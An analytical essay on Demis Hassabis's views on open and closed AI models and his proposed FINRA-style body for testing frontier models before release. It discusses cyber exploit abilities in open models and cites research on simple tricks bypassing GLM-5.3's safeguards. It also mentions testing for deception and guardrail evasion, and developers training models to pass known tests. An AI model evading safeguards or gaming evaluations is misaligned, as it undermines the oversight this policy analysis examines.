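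Hassabis could reply that a developer can give trusted defenders early access to the closed model. That is a reasonable answer in cybersecurity if the developer approves enough of them, but a poor one for a country worried about dependence, because a foreign company can withdraw access whenever it or its government likes. Nvidia has a financial interest in this debate because it sells the chips that people need to run open models themselves.

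Hassabis shared Huang's post and wrote that "a strong and secure open ecosystem" was important for the world to benefit from AI. He cited AlphaFold and Gemma as Google's contributions and called for responsible standards for both open and closed models. In the remarks Benzinga reports, he did not join Huang in asking for open frontier models.

### The terms of use that Google dropped

Until Gemma 4, Google attached its own terms of use to Gemma's weights. The terms prohibited uses such as creating malware, promoting violent extremism and giving instructions for obtaining illegal goods. Anyone who passed on the model or an altered version had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Google also reserved the right to restrict use that broke the rules.

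Gemma 4 instead carries Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and share the model for any purpose if they keep the required notices. Google told developers they could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

In doing so, Google gave up its right to sue people who misuse the model for breach of contract, along with an easy argument for asking a website to take down a harmful version. Neither was much use against a determined bad actor. Google could not sue someone it could not identify, and a person already risking prison by planning a terrorist attack is unlikely to be deterred by a contract.

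The old terms had more effect on companies with lawyers and reputations. Most of those are good actors, and some had to work out whether a medical or financial product was allowed. The terms could also have helped Google act against a business that openly sold, say, a tool for writing scam messages, because it would have had a name and an address. Google lost that option, although fraud is still illegal under any licence. It gave up a weak protection to make things easier for legitimate users, which seems a fair trade if the model is safe to publish. The old terms would not have made an unsafe model safe to publish.

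Google still restricts how people use its closed services, where it can enforce the restrictions. Google (2026) lists its Prohibited Use Policy and Frontier Safety Framework among the protections against misuse of its products.

### Why Gemini stays closed

Google's most capable general models are in its Gemini family, and the company can narrow access to them further when it wants to. It released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes its safety work. Google then offered another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users at first. It can investigate suspicious behaviour much more easily in a small group of known users than among all of Gemini's monthly users, who numbered roughly 750 million by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web. However, restricting access this way also makes almost all the good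 actors wait.

Google may be keeping Gemini's weights private for commercial reasons as well as to prevent misuse. It sells access to Gemini and builds it into its own products, and publishing the weights would let any competitor do the same without paying for the training. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the race between AI companies was "pretty life or death for them".

When Y Combinator's Garry Tan asked about open models in April 2026, Hassabis talked about resources and strategy and did not mention bad actors. He said nobody has enough spare computing power to make two frontier models at maximum size. That explains why Google does not train a second, open model to rival Gemini, but not why it withholds the weights of the Gemini models it has already trained, since publishing them would take hardly any computing power.

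Hassabis also explained why Google opens its smallest models. It wants to put them on Android phones, glasses and robots, where they are "vulnerable anyway", so "they might as well be actually fully open". This is partly right, because a skilled person can extract weights from a device they own. But extracting them takes work, and publishing them lets everyone else skip that work. The argument also covers only models that Google would put on such devices, which Hassabis described as the "nano size level". A model with 31 billion weights is far too big for a phone.

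His remaining reason was that he wanted "Western stacks" in open source, where he thought Chinese models were ahead. That gives Google a motive to make Gemma as good as it can, which conflicts with keeping it a year behind. Gemma also helps Google's business, since developers who learn to build with it may later pay for Gemini, and Hassabis said that sharing one set of small models between Google's devices and the public "works for us strategically".

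Google has also had reason to regret some of its past openness. Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that the company had published almost all its innovations, including "all of the things that the modern industry is built on". One of them was the transformer, which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT and overtake Google in chatbots. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Competition is a better explanation for that delay than the risk of misuse by terrorists.

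The timing is the best evidence that commercial interests mattered from the start. Google launched Gemini in December 2023 and kept the weights closed. Two months later, Hassabis told Patel that the models of that time were not dangerous. In August 2024, he suggested a rule that would have allowed Google to publish the original Gemini's weights at the end of that year, when the model was a year old and well behind the frontier. Google did not publish them. By then, the weights would probably not have let a bad actor do any harm that Meta's open models did not already allow.

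Hassabis's worry may still be sincere, and the safety case for keeping the newest models closed is much stronger than it was in 2023. But Google would probably keep Gemini closed even if nobody ever misused it, so keeping it closed is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks its models are. Its decisions about Gemma are more informative, because Google has a commercial reason to release those models and would have to act against that interest to withhold one for safety.

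## Hassabis's 2026 plan to test models before release

In an essay published on 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a body to test the most capable models before release. For more than two years he had asked how to keep powerful AI from bad actors, but he had not named an institution that could do it. The essay never uses the phrase "bad actors". It discusses what a model can do rather than who will use it, and testers can measure only the first in advance.

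He explained the urgency in an Axios interview published the same day. He called current AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months, by January 2028, open-source models beyond any government's control could have those abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. He also stressed that the major laboratories' more powerful future closed models would bring risks.

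In June, a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The government was unprepared, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release without an established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call".

### From voluntary review to a required pass

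The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Hassabis wants the AI industry to provide most of the money for a similar body under federal oversight. He told Axios that independent experts should hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world. The scheme has four steps:

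1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Labs help with the tests that bear on national security.
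3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US market.
4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.

The body would update its tests, perhaps quarterly at first, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train models to pass them. If the dangers became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. Hassabis writes that the scheme "could apply" to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. Models below the frontier, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

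Hassabis does not say what score a model would need to pass, and several of the steps suit closed models better than open ones. Developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the guardrails that the testing body checks. To test an open model properly, the body would first have to fine-tune it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Hassabis does not mention this. Without such a test, a model that is safe only because of its developer's filters could pass and then be released without them.

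### A failed American model and a posted Chinese one

Suppose an American company builds an open-weight frontier model, and the body finds that a fine-tuned version can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. As long as review is voluntary, the body itself could not stop the company from publishing the weights, though the company would face bad publicity and perhaps an emergency order like the one Anthropic received.

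Once passing is compulsory, the rule could work well in this case, because the government can threaten the company's American offices and bank accounts, and nobody outside the company has the weights yet. The company might still sell the model as a closed service, if that version passed with its filters on. But the law would have to treat posting weights on a website as deployment in the US market, which Hassabis does not address. Otherwise the company could post the weights for free even though it was forbidden to sell the model. Spies could also still steal the failed model from the company's servers.

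The other case has already occurred. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete cyber exploits (working methods of breaking into software through a flaw) on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but one would expect weak refusals from a model whose weights anyone can alter.

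Hassabis's body could test such a model without Z.ai's permission, since anyone can download it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has already done this with the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it was released, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Defenders can at least learn what to expect from such tests.

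If GLM-5.3 failed the tests, a US market rule could stop American cloud companies from hosting it and American businesses from building it into their products. The rule might also force American websites to take down the weights. But it could not delete existing copies or close foreign download sites, and a criminal gang abroad does not need access to the US market. Law-abiding American security teams would therefore lose the model while their attackers still had it, which is nearly the opposite of what Hassabis wants.

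The rule might do more good before the next release, because a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to submit its model early and fix what the testers found. That incentive is weak for a company that gives its weights away and earns its money in China. The US would need China's cooperation to influence such a company, and Hassabis hopes the American scheme will grow into shared international standards.

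### How much time a restriction buys

If open models eventually match the closed ones, restricting a closed model only delays the spread of its abilities. The capability gap gives a rough estimate of that delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index that scores old and new models on the same scale. It takes an open model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

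On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In October, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, applied the same idea to cybersecurity. They combined models' results into a single cyber score and looked for when the best closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level. They found a gap of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This does not prove that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, because Epoch AI tested a different model, weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared.

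The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark explains in *Import AI 465* that this result came from 70 narrow tasks, and that the gap was larger when the models had to chain many steps into a full intrusion. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

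Applied to Hassabis's deadline, these figures give a rough estimate of how much time defenders would have. If open models acquire a dangerous ability in January 2028 and trail public closed models by six or seven months, the closed models will have it by June or July 2027. If they trail by three months, the closed models will have it in October 2027. Restricting the closed models would give defenders three to seven months before anyone could download an equivalent. Defenders might get longer if a laboratory shared its findings while the model was still private, since, as Raschka notes, laboratories may reach a score well before they release anything.

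The security writer Bruce Schneier expects restrictions by the large companies to provide "a few months at best" (*Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*). Uren (2026) went further, arguing on Lawfare that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Anthropic's Claude Mythos moot. A few months can still be useful for securing software, though a delay that short would do little against a new pathogen. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after the announcement.

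#### Distillation

The gap may depend partly on distillation, which Google uses to shrink its own models. A competitor can also distil a closed model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This requires access to the service but not to the weights, and it saves the competitor some of the cost of working out how to produce such answers.

It is uncertain how much this helps Chinese developers keep up. Anson Ho asked in an April 2026 newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier through means such as distillation and talent.

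The effect of Hassabis's plan depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely mostly on it, limiting a closed model to approved users would keep out rivals who would copy the model as well as criminals who would misuse it. Open models would then take longer to catch up than today's gap suggests. If the developers rely mostly on their own research, a restriction won't slow them much.

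#### A threshold that keeps rising

The exemption for models below the frontier also becomes harder to justify over time. Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks as AI improves, so a model that counts as frontier one year may be exempt the next, even though it can do just as much harm.

Raschka's scores show how quickly this could happen. Suppose the body defined a frontier model as one that scores at least 90% as high as the best public model. On 3 December 2026 that was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368, so the threshold would have been about 331. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed a test, but Ergo, with 323, would have been exempt. Ergo's score matched the one Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, the month Washington cracked down on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. An equal overall score does not show that Ergo is as good at hacking as Fable 5, but this rule would not have required anyone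 to check.

A fixed danger threshold would avoid the problem, because the body could test any model that might help a novice make a pathogen, however far the frontier had moved. Hassabis leaves the body free to choose such benchmarks, but as models improved, the rules would cover more and more of the start-ups and universities he wants to spare. Supporters of open release would also repeat the marginal-risk argument that testing a tenth model with an ability adds little safety once nine others are available. A rising threshold would suit Google, since it would probably exempt any model released under Hassabis's old one-year-lag rule.

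### Five months into the warning

The cyber part of Hassabis's warning came true quickly. GLM-5.3 appeared within weeks of the interview, and Epoch AI's researchers then tested it on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes the code for its security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how GLM-5.3 used those fixes to find the original flaws and build attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal passwords. This was an experiment, but a criminal could download the same model.

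Criminals do seem to be using such models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that security agencies were warning of AI-assisted attacks in September, but that software makers' record number of patches had not yet been followed by a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers were using programs that security professionals had built to test their own defences, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

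The resellers offer unauthorised access to models through their online interfaces, so the NCSC's explanation covers more than downloadable weights. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each route. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, because the programs generate a lot of conspicuous activity as they search.

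So far, AI has mostly made ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is less alarming than what Hassabis described, but it still does damage because many organisations don't follow good practice. The NCSC pointed out that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long argued for open models, published an October newsletter titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He described that month's rush of critical vulnerabilities as the moment when those risks "started to materialize", but he also thought that the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working".

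There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Making and spreading a pathogen takes much more than completing such tasks. Nuclear weapons are even harder to make because they require enriched uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply. The biological and nuclear parts of the warning remain a forecast, and the period it covers has just over a year left.

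### Praise from rivals and suspicion of motives

Hassabis spent months describing the plan to the Trump administration, European officials and other laboratory leaders before he published it. His rivals' response was unusually warm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* lists praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent".

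They disagreed about what kind of regulator to create. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. Hassabis's plan gives the government the least direct control at the start and is probably the quickest to set up.

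Clark also identified the plan's main weakness with open models, although he was writing about Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. He observed that most AI policy assumes a few companies control access to the strongest systems, and that publishing the weights of a model like Kimi K3 would end that control. He expected this to greatly benefit entrepreneurs and anyone who wants their own AI, but also to cause harms that nobody could predict.

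Critics quoted by Axios feared regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have lawyers, security teams and government contacts to help them through certification, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. A closed developer could also pass by adding filters, while an open developer would have to make the model itself safe. There are good safety reasons for that difference, but it would help Google against competitors that give their models away.

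Hassabis can answer some of this. If passing the tests were compulsory, Gemini would have to pass them too, and a board with an independent majority would limit Google's influence. Much depends on who appoints the independent members and whether the body could survive if its largest funders stopped paying. Nine days after the essay, experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, similarly argued in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator worked.

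Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open-source software, argued for openness in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for te reo Māori and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants offline. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that "None of them asked permission". Hassabis's exemption would almost certainly cover such models. But Mozilla also found that open-weight models ranked fifth to eighth on a leading index on 1 September, just behind four closed ones, so several of them could exceed even a fairly high threshold. According to Krikorian, Washington had recently debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

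Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end". On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By 28 September it had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but was still only a plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and were now reportedly planning their own body. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires those who deal with the public to join. Without a similar law, three companies that keep their best models closed would have no power to make Moonshot or Z.ai submit models for testing.
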